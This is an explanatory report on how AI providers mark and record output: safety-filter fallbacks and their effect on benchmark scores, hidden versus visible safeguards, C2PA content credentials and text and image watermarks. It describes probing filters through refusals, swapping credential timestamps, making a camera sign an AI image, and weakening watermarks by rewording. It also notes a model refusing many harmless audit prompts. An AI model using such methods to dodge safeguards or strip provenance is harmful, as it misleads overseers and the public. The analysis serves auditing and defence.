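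When an answer is streamed, meaning the text appears as the model writes it, the filter may act partway through, after the opening event has named the requested model. Software that saves the model name from that event will attribute the whole answer to the wrong model unless it also reads the later entries.

The category does not identify the text that set off the classifier either. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for its apps, explains that the checks cover memory, search results, files and content from connected services as well as the latest message. A user can therefore trigger a fallback with text they never typed. The apps show a notice and label the answer with the model that wrote it. Users can also turn off automatic switching, so that the conversation pauses instead and they decide what to do.

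The most important limit of these fields is that they record only a classifier's decision to decline. They don't record a safeguard that changes how the same model answers, which is the kind Anthropic withdrew in June. Such a safeguard may therefore have changed a response that has no refusal and no fallback block.

### Whose score is it?

Filters also affect anyone who tests a model, because a benchmark score may combine the work of two models. In Anthropic's run of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, 20.9 percent of Fable 5's trials hit a safety refusal and continued on Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent, between Mythos 5 at 88.0 and Opus 4.8 at 82.7. Anthropic reported no separate Fable 5 score for ProgramBench, where the task is to rebuild a program from its compiled form, because its cybersecurity classifiers block that kind of work.

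*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes several ways outside testers counted the switched answers. Artificial Analysis, which compares models on a combined index, found fallbacks on about 8 percent of tasks and included them in the score. Vals AI, another testing company, published results both with the fallback answers and with every refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 93.18 percent and ranked second with fallback answers included, but fell to 55.56 percent and 94th place when refusals counted as failures. The 37.62-point difference means that about two in five of the correct answers in the higher score came from Opus 4.8.

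Both scores are valid. A company choosing a model for its chemists would want the score that includes fallbacks, while a researcher measuring Fable 5's capabilities would want to exclude them. Both need to know which model answered each question. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the evaluators reported that about 35 percent of tasks triggered a refusal. The pass rate was 22.8 percent on tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6 percent on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, recorded these switches in a separate log event and not in the answer text, so the evaluators had to search the logs to separate the two groups.

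Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for running evaluations, now does much of this sorting. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, it records the requested model, the model that served each response and the number of fallbacks in each test item, so evaluators can filter out the affected items. It also handles turns that went straight to the fallback model, although these have no handoff to record.

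Without a fallback, Inspect by default passes a refused item on for scoring, and it typically gets zero. Evaluators can't tell from the score alone whether the model was unable to do the task or a filter stopped it. This matters particularly for safety research, because filters are most likely to act in tests of dangerous capabilities, where a zero could make a capable model look harmless. Evaluators can choose to make refusals raise an error instead.

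Inspect's documentation also shows how quickly these formats diverge. According to that documentation, Anthropic's API does not report the refusal category when a fallback model answers, but Anthropic's current guide includes it in the "trigger" field. Inspect's cost estimates exclude any attempt refused before output, so they are too low when the refusal falls into one of the three charged categories.

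### The argument for hiding a safeguard

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explained why it started with hidden safeguards. People can probe a visible safeguard by sending it many requests and using the refusals to work out roughly where its limits are. A visible filter therefore has to withstand repeated testing, which takes time to get right. Anthropic argued that it could target a hidden filter more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives.

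This is a trade-off, and ordinary users are among those who benefit from a narrower filter. After the reversal, Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers.

In one test of OpenAI's cybersecurity monitor, outside experts spent 2,151 hours looking for content that the monitor should have blocked but didn't. They submitted 279 reports, of which 132 were genuine misses. The monitor was set to block flagged content, so the testers could see when it acted. OpenAI did not run the same exercise with a hidden filter, so the result does not show how much the visible blocks helped the testers. Feedback is also useful to defenders, since OpenAI planned to use the reports to fix the gaps.

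Hiding the filter's action can also harm users, even if the filter is narrow. A refused user can rephrase the question or go elsewhere, but a user who receives a deliberately weakened answer may rely on it. That user also can't appeal, because without a safety message they would not know there was anything to report. OpenAI asks people who believe it has wrongly blocked them to send the exact safety message, the model, the time and, if available, the request ID.

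The trade-off may also be temporary. By September 2026, about three months after Anthropic made its safeguards on frontier AI development visible, it listed that category among those with its lowest false-positive rates. This is the company's own measurement, and it published no figures. But it suggests that hiding the safeguard mainly gave Anthropic time, and that a visible filter could become fairly precise once the company had worked on it.

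Providers have other ways to discourage probing. Anthropic charges for early refusals in three categories to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. OpenAI tracks risky behaviour across an account and can restrict access if it continues. Both measures most affect people who trigger the filter repeatedly. They can also affect a security team or biology laboratory whose legitimate work looks suspicious, so both companies offer verification programmes for such users.

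### Disclosing the category but not the details

For the filters they disclose, both companies reveal that a filter acted and often the broad policy area, but not the classifier's scores, thresholds or detailed rules. Schmalbach's route receipt makes a similar distinction.

The category is more useful to an honest user than to someone testing the filter. A person who deliberately sends a request about malware already knows what the filter is likely to block, so the word "cyber" adds little. The bank's customer, whose email set off the same filter, may not know what went wrong. With the category, the bank can judge whether the refusal was plausible, report a mistake, or apply for verified access if its fraud team keeps hitting the same block.

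Category-level disclosure only partly addresses Anthropic's original concern. The tester still learns whether each request got through, but the disclosure limits what else they learn. Providers that want to make repeated testing harder still need the account-level measures.

The categories could be more informative without revealing how a filter works. OpenAI's extra safety checks can start because of the current request or because of recent activity on the account. In the second case they may apply to every request, including those unrelated to cybersecurity or biology, and the current notice does not show which case applies. The "cyber_policy" error is similarly ambiguous. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, it can mean either that the company has temporarily revoked access or, for customers whose data OpenAI does not retain, that it has flagged a single request. If a customer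 does not supply separate identifiers for its end users, one person's activity can cause the whole organisation to lose access. A field that specified whether the action applied to a request, a user or an organisation would help the customer respond, and it would reveal little to a tester about what the filter detects.

There may still be rare cases where a provider has good reason to hide a safeguard from the caller. The provider could record the action in a log for auditors and mark the field in the response as redacted. But if "redacted" appeared only on the affected answers, it would reveal that the safeguard had acted. The provider would have to return "redacted" for every request to that model and rely on the auditors to check how often the safeguard acted.

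## How do content credentials work, and what happens to them after publication?

Someone who sees an AI-generated image on a website doesn't see the provider's API response, so they can learn about the image's origin only from information that the file contains or leads to. The main format for this information comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose participants include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. C2PA calls the record a Content Credential or, in its technical documents, a manifest. AI generators, cameras and editing programs can all attach credentials. The first consumer camera to do so was Leica's M11-P, in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

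### The parts of a credential

Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification (2026) defines a credential as a set of assertions, a claim and a signature. Assertions are statements about the file, such as which program created it and when. One of them must be a "hard binding", which is a hash of the file's contents. The claim lists the assertions, with a hash of each, and names the software that built the credential. That software then signs the claim.

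This structure makes tampering detectable. If someone alters a pixel, the file no longer matches the hash in the hard binding. An altered assertion no longer matches the claim, and altering the claim invalidates the signature.

The hard binding can't cover the whole file, because the credential usually sits inside the file and contains the hash. The software therefore leaves the credential's bytes out of the hash. It may also leave out other metadata, such as a photograph's location, and anyone can then change that metadata without causing a hash mismatch.

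The claim also separates "created" assertions, which the signer vouches for, from "gathered" ones, which came from elsewhere. A caption that a user typed would normally be gathered, so the signature shows that nobody has changed the caption since it was signed but does not make the signer responsible for it.

To check the signature, a verifier needs to know whose key made it, so the credential includes a certificate in which a certificate authority confirms who holds the key. The verifier's software checks whether that authority is on C2PA's trust list or another list it accepts. The signer is usually the maker of the program or device, not the person who used it. C2PA keeps a second trust list for time-stamping authorities, which confirm that a signature existed at a certain time (C2PA, 2025).

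A credential can reach three levels. It is well-formed if it follows the rules of the format. It is valid if the signature is also correct and nobody has changed the credential since signing. It is trusted if the certificate also leads back to an accepted authority. A forger could set up its own certificate authority and produce a valid credential in a famous company's name, so a verifier that reported only "valid" would leave out the most important check.

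### One image, from creation to verification

Suppose the bank's marketing team asks an image generator for a picture of a new branch, then uses an AI editing tool to remove a tree from the background. The worked examples in C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) show what each program would record.

| Step | Entries in the credential | What a verifier can conclude from a trusted credential |
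|---|---|---|
| Creation | A "created" action with the time, the generator's name and version, and a code for media made entirely by a trained model | The generator's maker stated that its program made this image with AI, and the protected parts of the file have not changed since |
| Removing the tree | An "opened" action that links to the first credential, then an "edited" action with a code for content altered with AI and, if known, the coordinates of the changed area | The editor's maker stated that its program altered an existing image with AI, and the protected parts of the new file have not changed since |
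| Cropping in a program without credential support | None | If the old credential is still in the file, the hash no longer matches, so something has changed, but the verifier can't tell what |

After the edit, the verifier cannot fully recheck the first credential, because its hash belongs to the original picture and the file now contains the edited one. The editing program is supposed to check the original when it opens it and include the result in the new credential. According to C2PA, the verifier can see that this check took place but cannot repeat it without the original file. The verifier therefore has to rely on the editing program's report of the check, which the new signature covers.

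Similarly, if the team crops the picture in a program that doesn't support content credentials and then reopens it in one that does, the new signer implicitly vouches for a crop that its software didn't make.

### Which facts can a credential carry?

The format is best at recording provenance. It has separate codes for media made entirely by AI, existing media that AI has altered, and composites with at least one AI-generated element. It can also record where in a file a change was made, for example by marking seconds 32.5 to 47 of a video as the part where AI replaced a speaker's face.

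Content credentials don't have to record which version of a model made an image. The basic entry names the tool and its version, which may stay the same when a provider changes the underlying model. Version 2.4 of the specification, released in April 2026, added an "AI disclosure" assertion with optional fields for the model's name and a unique identifier, though the identifier need not refer to a fixed snapshot of the model. The only required field is the model type. Google's (2026) published code for this assertion gives "c2pa.types.model.onnx" as an example of a type. ONNX is a file format that many unrelated models use, so a provider could fill in the required field without revealing which model made the image.

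The same assertion can record how closely a person was involved, with the values "fully_autonomous", "prompt_guided" and "human_validated". This field partly overlaps with the reviewer's role in HL7's health-record guide.

The AI disclosure has no field for compute, but a credential can include the "recipe" for an image, meaning the prompt, any reference images and settings such as the random seed. C2PA's example settings include 50 inference steps. Image models that work in steps usually run at least once per step, so the number helps compare the compute used for two images from the same model at the same size. Like a token count, it can't be converted into an amount of compute without knowing more about the model.

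The AI disclosure also has no field for a request ID or the status of a safety filter. If a filter blocks a request, there is no image to carry a credential, so a credential could at most record that a filter redirected the request or changed the result.

Companies can add their own fields, such as C2PA's example "com.fabrikam.assetId". A generator could store a request ID in such a field, which would let an investigator who has only the image ask the provider for the matching log entry. A random ID would mean little to strangers, but the provider could use it to link a published image to a customer's account. Prompts are riskier to include because they may contain personal information, and anyone who has the file can read the credential.

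It is unclear whether any major generator includes an exact model version, a request ID or a filter status in its images' credentials. Published audits have mostly examined whether social media platforms label AI images, not which fields the credentials contain. Anyone with an image's original file can check for these fields by opening its credential in a verification tool.

### Why plain text is difficult

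The bank's assistant mostly produces text, and a credential is much harder to attach to text than to a picture. An image file has space for metadata that viewers don't display. Plain text has no such space, so when a customer copies an answer from a chat window into an email, only the characters are copied.

C2PA's solution is to use invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each text character, includes 256 "variation selectors", which normally follow another character and select a particular form of it. A byte also has 256 possible values, so software can convert each byte of a credential into one variation selector and insert the sequence into the text, where it usually survives copying and pasting. A 10,000-byte credential would add 10,000 invisible characters, even to a two-sentence answer.

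Constable and Hadley (2026) argue that C2PA's method of embedding metadata in plain text breaks the Unicode standard's rules for variation selectors, the invisible characters it uses. In *Embedded Metadata in "Plain" Text*, a discussion document for Unicode's technical committee, they acknowledge that C2PA recommends placing these characters where they are unlikely to disrupt searching or display. But Unicode has already deprecated or abandoned several attempts to put markup into invisible characters, and its advisers think AI labels belong in structured formats such as web pages and PDFs.

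*Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes two further methods that version 2.4 offers for structured text. A web page can include the credential, or a link to it, in an HTML tag. Source code and configuration files can hold it in a comment block between fixed start and end markers, which the *c2pa_structured_text* library implements. PDFs can already contain credentials, which can specify, for example, that AI wrote paragraphs 3 to 5 of the first section.

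None of these methods suits a chat answer very well, because people often quote, shorten and rewrite text, while a photograph usually circulates as a whole file. A customer who copies only one sentence may not copy the invisible characters, and if they copy the whole answer but correct a typing error, the hash no longer matches. For the bank's assistant, the API response and the provider's log are likely to remain the better record.

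### What happens after upload

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file remove its credential. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *Are C2PA metadata chunks intentionally stripped from images uploaded to ChatGPT?*, a user described uploading an OpenAI-generated image to ChatGPT and finding that the copy in the chat had no credential, although OpenAI's verification page could read the credential in the original. This is a single report, and it relies partly on ChatGPT's description of the file.

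The larger tests have measured whether platforms display a label. For *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, which Indicator published in March 2026, a journalist made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label AI content.

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
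| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About half |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) |

These results were mostly an improvement on those from October 2025, when Indicator found, after publishing 516 posts over three weeks, that five major platforms repeatedly failed to label AI content. By March every platform except Instagram had increased the share it labelled, and Google was attaching credentials more consistently.

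Some failures began with the generator. Meta did not appear to attach credentials to images and videos from meta.ai, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee. *AI disclosure on social media*, an analysis by the news industry's standards body, IPTC, found that Meta AI instead put an AI code in an ordinary metadata field. Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. People can easily edit such a field, so it is what *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) calls non-secure provenance. By contrast, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. The label also depended on the device used for the upload.

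Other studies looked at content already on the platforms. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) reports that Kuipers (2025) found AI labels on 52 percent of YouTube Shorts with AI hashtags and 38 percent of comparable TikTok videos. Creators had applied most of these labels themselves, so the figures overstate how often machine-readable metadata led to a label. The same paper cites an audit in which the research group AI Forensics found that Instagram's AI labels did not appear on its website.

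Testing whether platforms display labels can't establish how often credentials survive. A platform may read the credential, show a label and then delete the metadata from the copy it publishes, leaving a journalist who downloads the image with no credential to verify. Another platform may keep the credential but show no label. An auditor would have to download each test file and check it again to distinguish these cases, which can't be done from Indicator's or Kuipers's labelling rates.

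Platforms have some new reasons to handle credentials better. C2PA (2026) announced in July that TikTok had joined its steering committee, although Meta's example shows that a seat there does not guarantee adoption. Emerging Europe's *Europe’s AI labelling rules arrive* (2026) reports that the EU's voluntary code on AI labelling commits signatories to preserving existing marks and adding signed metadata and watermarks.

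### Durable credentials

C2PA addresses missing metadata with "durable" credentials, which have a copy in an online repository and a way to find that copy from the content. It also recommends storing credentials in a repository when the file format can't hold them.

The link can be an invisible watermark or a fingerprint. A watermark can contain a reference to the stored credential. Software calculates a fingerprint from features of the picture that survive resizing or compression, without adding anything to the picture, and then searches a database for a close match. If a website stripped the credential from the bank's picture, a journalist's software could use either method to retrieve the stored copy.

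The recovered credential supports a weaker conclusion than an embedded one. The website has probably compressed the picture, so its hash no longer matches, and the journalist can't confirm that the picture is otherwise unchanged. If someone had altered the name on the branch after removing the credential, the watermark or fingerprint might still lead to the record of the original, so the specification forbids using either as a hard binding. A credential can include a small preview of the original, which would help the journalist spot an obvious alteration.

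Durable credentials also depend on somebody maintaining the repository and on the journalist's software being able to find it. They work best when the generator stores the credential and adds the watermark at creation, but someone planning to deceive others would choose a generator that doesn't do this. How well the watermark survives is a separate problem.

### What a valid signature leaves open

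In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) analyzed the security of versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the content credentials specification and concluded that it does not yet achieve its own security goals. They argue that the underlying cryptography is sound but that the specification uses it badly.

Their clearest example concerns revocation, an authority's withdrawal of a certificate after someone misuses or steals its key. Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III camera sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's verification tool still reported the signature as valid. Another approved tool reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. The specification allows this outcome because a credential fails only if a check returns "revoked", and a tool that skips the check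 merely records that it did so.

The researchers also replaced an image's trusted time-stamp without detection, because the signature does not cover it. The signature does cover the creation time in the assertions, which is therefore safer evidence of which model version was in use, though it depends on the signer's clock. In another test, they changed the location in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and a verification tool displayed the false location because the phone excludes that field from the hash.

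Credentials can also expire. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. This is a serious problem for evidence, because investigations and court cases often take longer than a year.

Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence for now. Their objections seem much more serious when a credential is supposed to prove that a picture came from a camera than when an AI company routinely labels its own images, since the company has no reason to forge the label. C2PA adopted some of their suggestions in version 2.3, but the researchers found that version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns.

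In 2024, NTIA described two limits that better cryptography would not remove. First, a missing credential doesn't necessarily show anything about where a picture came from. C2PA says "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without credentials, and advises against drawing conclusions from the absence alone. Second, a trusted signature doesn't make a statement true. Signed receipts for API requests have the same problem.

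A trusted credential can even omit AI without anyone lying. Suppose someone downloads the stripped picture of the branch, brightens it by hand in an editing program that supports credentials, and saves it. The program has no information showing that AI made the original, so it records an ingredient of unknown provenance, which C2PA does not treat as an error, and then a human edit. The new credential would have a trusted signature and accurately describe the last change, but it would not mention AI.

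## How do watermarks work, and how much can they say?

A watermark is part of the content, so it can stay with a picture or a paragraph after a website removes the metadata. It also suits plain text, which content credentials handle badly. But it holds far less information than a credential. Most text watermarks now in use only help determine whether a generator with a particular key probably produced or processed the text.

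### The green list

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described an early scheme that is still the easiest to follow. A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and software converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to them. The watermark adds three steps:

1. The software combines a secret key with the previous token to seed a random number generator.
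2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The same key and previous token always produce the same split.
3. The software raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount, then picks a token as usual.

In one of the paper's experiments, the increase makes a green token about seven times as likely as a red token that would otherwise have been equally likely. The increase has little effect when only one token makes sense. For example, after "Barack", the model will still write "Obama" even if that token is red.

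The detector needs the key but not the model. It recreates the split for each token in a passage and counts the green ones. Someone who writes without the key will use green tokens only about as often as chance predicts, so the detector measures how far the count exceeds chance:

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Here T is the number of tokens in the passage, g is the number of green tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The numerator is the surplus of green tokens, and the denominator is how much g typically varies by chance.

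Suppose the green list is half the vocabulary (γ = 0.5) and 65 percent of the tokens in a passage are green. For a passage of 200 tokens:

z = (130 − 100) / √(0.5 × 0.5 × 200) = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2

For a passage of 50 tokens with the same share of green:

z = (32.5 − 25) / √(0.5 × 0.5 × 50) = 7.5 / 3.54 ≈ 2.1

The watermark is equally strong in both passages, but the shorter one has a quarter of the text and therefore half the z-score. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a threshold of 4, which unmarked text exceeds by chance about three times in 100,000. Only the longer passage clears that threshold. Lowering the threshold to about 2.1 would catch the shorter one, but it would also flag about 1.7 percent of unmarked passages. Among 10,000 human-written passages, that means roughly 170 false alarms, compared with an average of less than one at a threshold of 4.

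If 65 percent of a passage's tokens are green, it needs about 178 tokens, or some 130 words, to reach a z-score of 4. This is close to the EU voluntary code's 200-token threshold for exempting short texts. Many of the bank assistant's answers would be shorter.

A stronger watermark can be detected in less text. In an experiment with 200-token passages, about 160 tokens were green on average, and the detector identified the watermark in 98.4 percent of the passages. Most of the passages it missed allowed little freedom in word choice, often because the model was reproducing memorised text.

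The false-alarm rate also depends on how the detector counts repeated phrases. If a person's text repeats a green phrase many times, a detector that counts every repetition could flag the text as watermarked. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated sequence only once.

### Tournament sampling

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in *Nature* in 2024, replaces the green list with a tournament. The software draws several candidates for the next token, say eight, using the model's probabilities, so a likely word may appear more than once. The key and the last few tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for every candidate in each round. The software compares candidates in pairs, keeps the one with the higher score, and breaks ties at random. The candidate left after three rounds becomes the next token. Over a long passage, the chosen tokens have higher scores than chance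 would produce, and a detector with the key can measure the difference.

Some text can hardly carry a watermark because the tournament has few or no different candidates to choose between. After "2 + 2 =", all eight candidates will probably be "4", so "4" wins whatever the scores are. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives this example and adds that computer code, which often has to be exact, generally has less of the watermark than other text.

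A green list makes green words more common than they would be under the model's own probabilities. In a tournament, each candidate's chance of winning, averaged over all possible keys, equals the probability the model gave it. Anthropic, whose watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, describes this as changing only the source of the randomness.

Google DeepMind tested whether users would notice watermarks by adding them to some of its Gemini assistant's responses. In a trial of nearly 20 million responses, it found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings between marked and unmarked text. In a separate study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side also saw no difference in quality. These results are good evidence about ordinary conversations, but ratings are an imprecise measure of quality on difficult work. *Watermark Claims Under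 Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) cites experiments in which watermarks made models worse at some tasks or at following instructions.

### What is marked now, and who can check

Text watermarks became common in the second half of 2026, mainly because of EU law. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 Claude models whose text is watermarked worldwide, including, in most cases, when they are used through cloud partners. On six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if the caller changes the sampling settings, which control how readily the model picks less likely words.

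OpenAI announced its own watermarking scheme, textGrain, on 5 October. The company planned to watermark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU within weeks and to let API customers anywhere turn the watermark on for some models (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations".

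Other companies now use SynthID, Google's watermark for images, video and audio. It makes small changes to pixels or sound frequencies that people can't perceive but trained software can detect. OpenAI began adding it to images in May 2026, alongside content credentials. In October, Google opened a website where anyone who signs in can upload a file and check for the mark. The site recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, and Apple is due to follow, according to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026). Google says more than 180 billion items now carry the mark (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026).

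| Watermark | Content | Who can use the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's version of SynthID-Text | Text | Eligible organisations, such as regulators, media and researchers, and selected businesses |
| OpenAI's textGrain | Text | Researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves |
| SynthID | Images, video and audio | Anyone, within daily limits |

The public site returns either "Watermark detected" or "Watermark not detected" for an image, and for video and audio it also points to the marked segments. Like a missing content credential, a "Watermark not detected" result is not evidence that a person made the file. The file may come from another company's model, or heavy editing may have weakened the mark (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*).

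A positive result can also be wrong, and the share of flags that are wrong depends on how many of the tested passages are marked. OpenAI reported that its text detector found about 80 percent of marked 200-token passages on psychology and about 95 percent of 400-token ones, with a target of 1 percent false alarms. It did much worse on mathematics, where there is less choice of words. Suppose a fact-checking organisation tests 1,000 passages of 200 tokens, and OpenAI's models wrote 100 of them. At those rates, the detector would flag about 80 of the 100 and 9 of the other 900, so about 90 percent of its flags would be right. If the models had written only 10 of the 1,000, it would flag about 8 of them and about 10 others, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

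A correct positive also doesn't show who wrote the text. Anthropic warns that its detector cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A translation by Claude carries the mark because Claude chose every word, even though the ideas came from someone else. If the bank's customer presented a marked copy of the assistant's wrong answer, the mark would suggest that Claude was involved, but it would not show that the text came from the bank's assistant, because text from anyone else's conversation with Claude would carry the same kind of mark.

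### How many bits fit in a paragraph?

Researchers call a watermark "zero-bit" if it shows only that it is present, and "multi-bit" if it also carries a message. *ArcMark* (2026) suggests that this message could identify the model and the user that generated a text.

The message has to draw on the same limited supply of free word choices. According to *SimpleMark* (2026), a longer message generally requires a larger change to the model's word probabilities, which makes the mark easier for an adversary to notice. Schemes that leave the probabilities unchanged on average also have a limit, and *ArcMark* derives a formula for the most bits each token can reliably carry.

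Several 2026 schemes carry messages closer to a useful length. *WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) spreads each part of the message over many tokens and adds an error-correcting code, which lets the detector repair some misread bits. *CORE-BREW* (2026) splits the message into blocks and places them one after another in the text.

| Scheme | Message length | Text length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
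| WeaveMark | 32 bits | 200 tokens | 89.8% of messages recovered (20.8% with the earlier scheme BiMark) |
| CORE-BREW | 7 bits | 500 tokens | 93.2% of bits correct |
| CORE-BREW | 49 bits | 500 tokens | 85.1% of bits correct |

The percentages for the two schemes measure different things. Getting 85.1 percent of the bits right is less impressive than it looks, because guessing would get half of them right. On average, about seven of the 49 bits are wrong. CORE-BREW is more dependable at detecting that a mark is present. It detected the mark in at least 93 percent of marked texts at every message length, and wrongly flagged at most 0.17 percent of unmarked ones.

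In *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026) tested messages of up to 64 bits. They argue that the usual measures offer little practical insight and propose a confidence score for each bit, which would help an investigator see which parts of a recovered message to trust.

A typical request ID has 128 bits. At WeaveMark's rate of 32 bits per 200 tokens, embedding one would take about 800 tokens, or 600 words. An answer about a bank transfer might be 100 words long, too short to hold the ID. Even in a long enough answer, if the software split the ID into four 32-bit parts, each with an 89.8 percent chance of arriving intact, the whole ID would survive only about 65 percent of the time.

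A text watermark cannot practically carry the record itself. A 10,000-byte credential contains 80,000 bits, which would require half a million tokens of text at the same rate.

A watermark is much better suited to pointing to a record that the provider stores. The record can be as long as necessary, and its private details stay with the provider. If the provider kept the text, it can also catch a misread pointer by comparing the passage with the logged answer. Without that comparison, a few wrong bits could lead an investigator to a different customer's request. Durable content credentials for images already use a watermark this way, to find a stored copy of the credentials.

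The pointer could also be shorter than a normal request ID. Thirty-two bits allow about 4.3 billion values, so a provider that answered a billion requests a day would use them up in under five days. Sixty-four bits would last for millions of years. But investigators may not always need the exact request. Ten bits could distinguish 1,024 model snapshots, and twelve more could identify the date over eleven years. This 22-bit message would be well within the lengths researchers have tested, and it would show which version gave the bank's customer the wrong answer without identifying the customer.

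Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced anything like this. Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the chat, and OpenAI's text detector reports only whether it finds a mark. This protects users' privacy, because a pointer, like a request ID in an image's credential, could link copied text to a customer's account.

A provider could instead give each model version its own key and try every key on a passage. The watermark wouldn't need to carry a message, but each extra key would add another chance of a false alarm. With 19 keys and a 1 percent false-alarm rate for each, about 17 percent of unmarked passages would match at least one key. To reduce false alarms, the provider would have to set a stricter threshold, and would miss more of the short watermarked passages.

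### What editing does to the mark

In most text schemes, a token's score depends on both the token and those before it, so changing one token can also disrupt the scores of the tokens that follow. If an editor changed a quarter of the tokens at random in the green-list example, only about 56 percent of the tokens would be unchanged and still follow the same token as before. The z for the 200-token passage would fall from 4.2 to about 2.4, below the detection threshold. With 1,000 tokens, it would fall from 9.5 to about 5.3, still above the threshold. The same edits remove more of the signal in schemes that use several preceding tokens.

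OpenAI's own results show that textGrain's detection rate fell steeply, to 17 percent, after changes to a quarter of the words. Rijo reports that the mark mostly disappears when someone rewords or translates the text. Anthropic publishes no comparable rates, but it expects light editing to leave some of the mark and a complete rewrite to remove it. The two companies' statements are compatible, since most people would not call changing a quarter of the words a light edit.

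Error correction helps multi-bit marks survive smaller changes. When 10 percent of the tokens in a 200-token passage were replaced, WeaveMark recovered 86.0 percent of 16-bit messages, compared with 30.7 percent for BiMark.

Image watermarks hold up better than text watermarks because a picture has far more places to put a signal than a paragraph does. In an October 2025 paper, Google DeepMind researchers tested SynthID-O, a version of the image watermark for outside partners, against a range of image transformations. Even under the worst of them, it detected 99.72 percent of marked images with 0.1 percent false alarms, according to Rijo. The next best method detected 83.37 percent. Google ran these tests itself, on one version, and has published no accuracy figures for its public site. That site is part of a service that handles about a million checks a day. If the site's false-alarm rate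 were also 0.1 percent, it could wrongly flag up to 1,000 unmarked files a day.

Such tests measure known kinds of processing, but someone trying to defeat a watermark can adapt. Bengio and colleagues concluded in late 2025 that defences were lagging behind adaptive attacks. People can also forge watermarks, so even a strong positive result is better evidence when the provider finds a matching entry in its log.

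### Checking without the key

Outsiders may want to check a provider's claim that its system uses a watermark. In September 2026, Desyatirikov tried to do this for Claude without access to Anthropic's detector. Desyatirikov had the model write a number followed by one of four fruits, such as plums or kiwis, and repeated this thousands of times with different numbers. A watermark of this type should make the model favour different fruits after different numbers.

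None of the first ten versions of the test found a mark on Claude Fable 5.1, although Anthropic said there was one. One possible reason is a feature of SynthID-Text that leaves repeated sequences unmarked. If Claude's version also counts sequences repeated from the user's prompt, a test that has the model copy a number from the prompt is checking unmarked text. Desyatirikov confirmed on an open model that this could happen, but could not tell whether it happened in Claude.

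In a redesigned test, the model had to assemble the number itself. The chance that Fable 5.1 would choose a particular fruit now varied by 57 percentage points between numbers. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic had not yet marked, it varied by 7 and 12 points. This looks like a watermark, but the result was still "inconclusive" under the audit's planned criteria. Fable refused 44 percent of the requests, and more often for some numbers than others, which could have distorted the result. An open model without a watermark also showed a shift of about the same size.

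The best evidence came later, when Anthropic began marking the other two models and one of them developed a shift as large as Fable's, with no refusals. Desyatirikov thinks this favours a watermark but doesn't settle the question. By contrast, a detector with the key can often tell from a few hundred tokens whether text is marked. Outsiders who want to verify that a provider marks its text therefore depend heavily on access to the detector, and both companies still decide who can use their text detectors.

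### Open-weight models

The green list and the tournament both act when software picks the next token, so whoever runs that software decides whether to include the watermark. A developer can therefore promise to mark text from its own service, but not text from copies that others run from the model's published weights.

This gap is serious because some of the worst misuse happens there. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

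Developers can instead embed a distinctive pattern in the model's weights, which helps to identify the model if it turns up somewhere else. A model can also learn a watermark by training on marked text, and will then tend to produce marked text with ordinary sampling software. But users can train the weights further, which may weaken either kind of mark. And because every copy of the model starts with the same weights, a mark in them can identify the model but can't carry a different ID for each request.

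## What must be attached to AI output by law?

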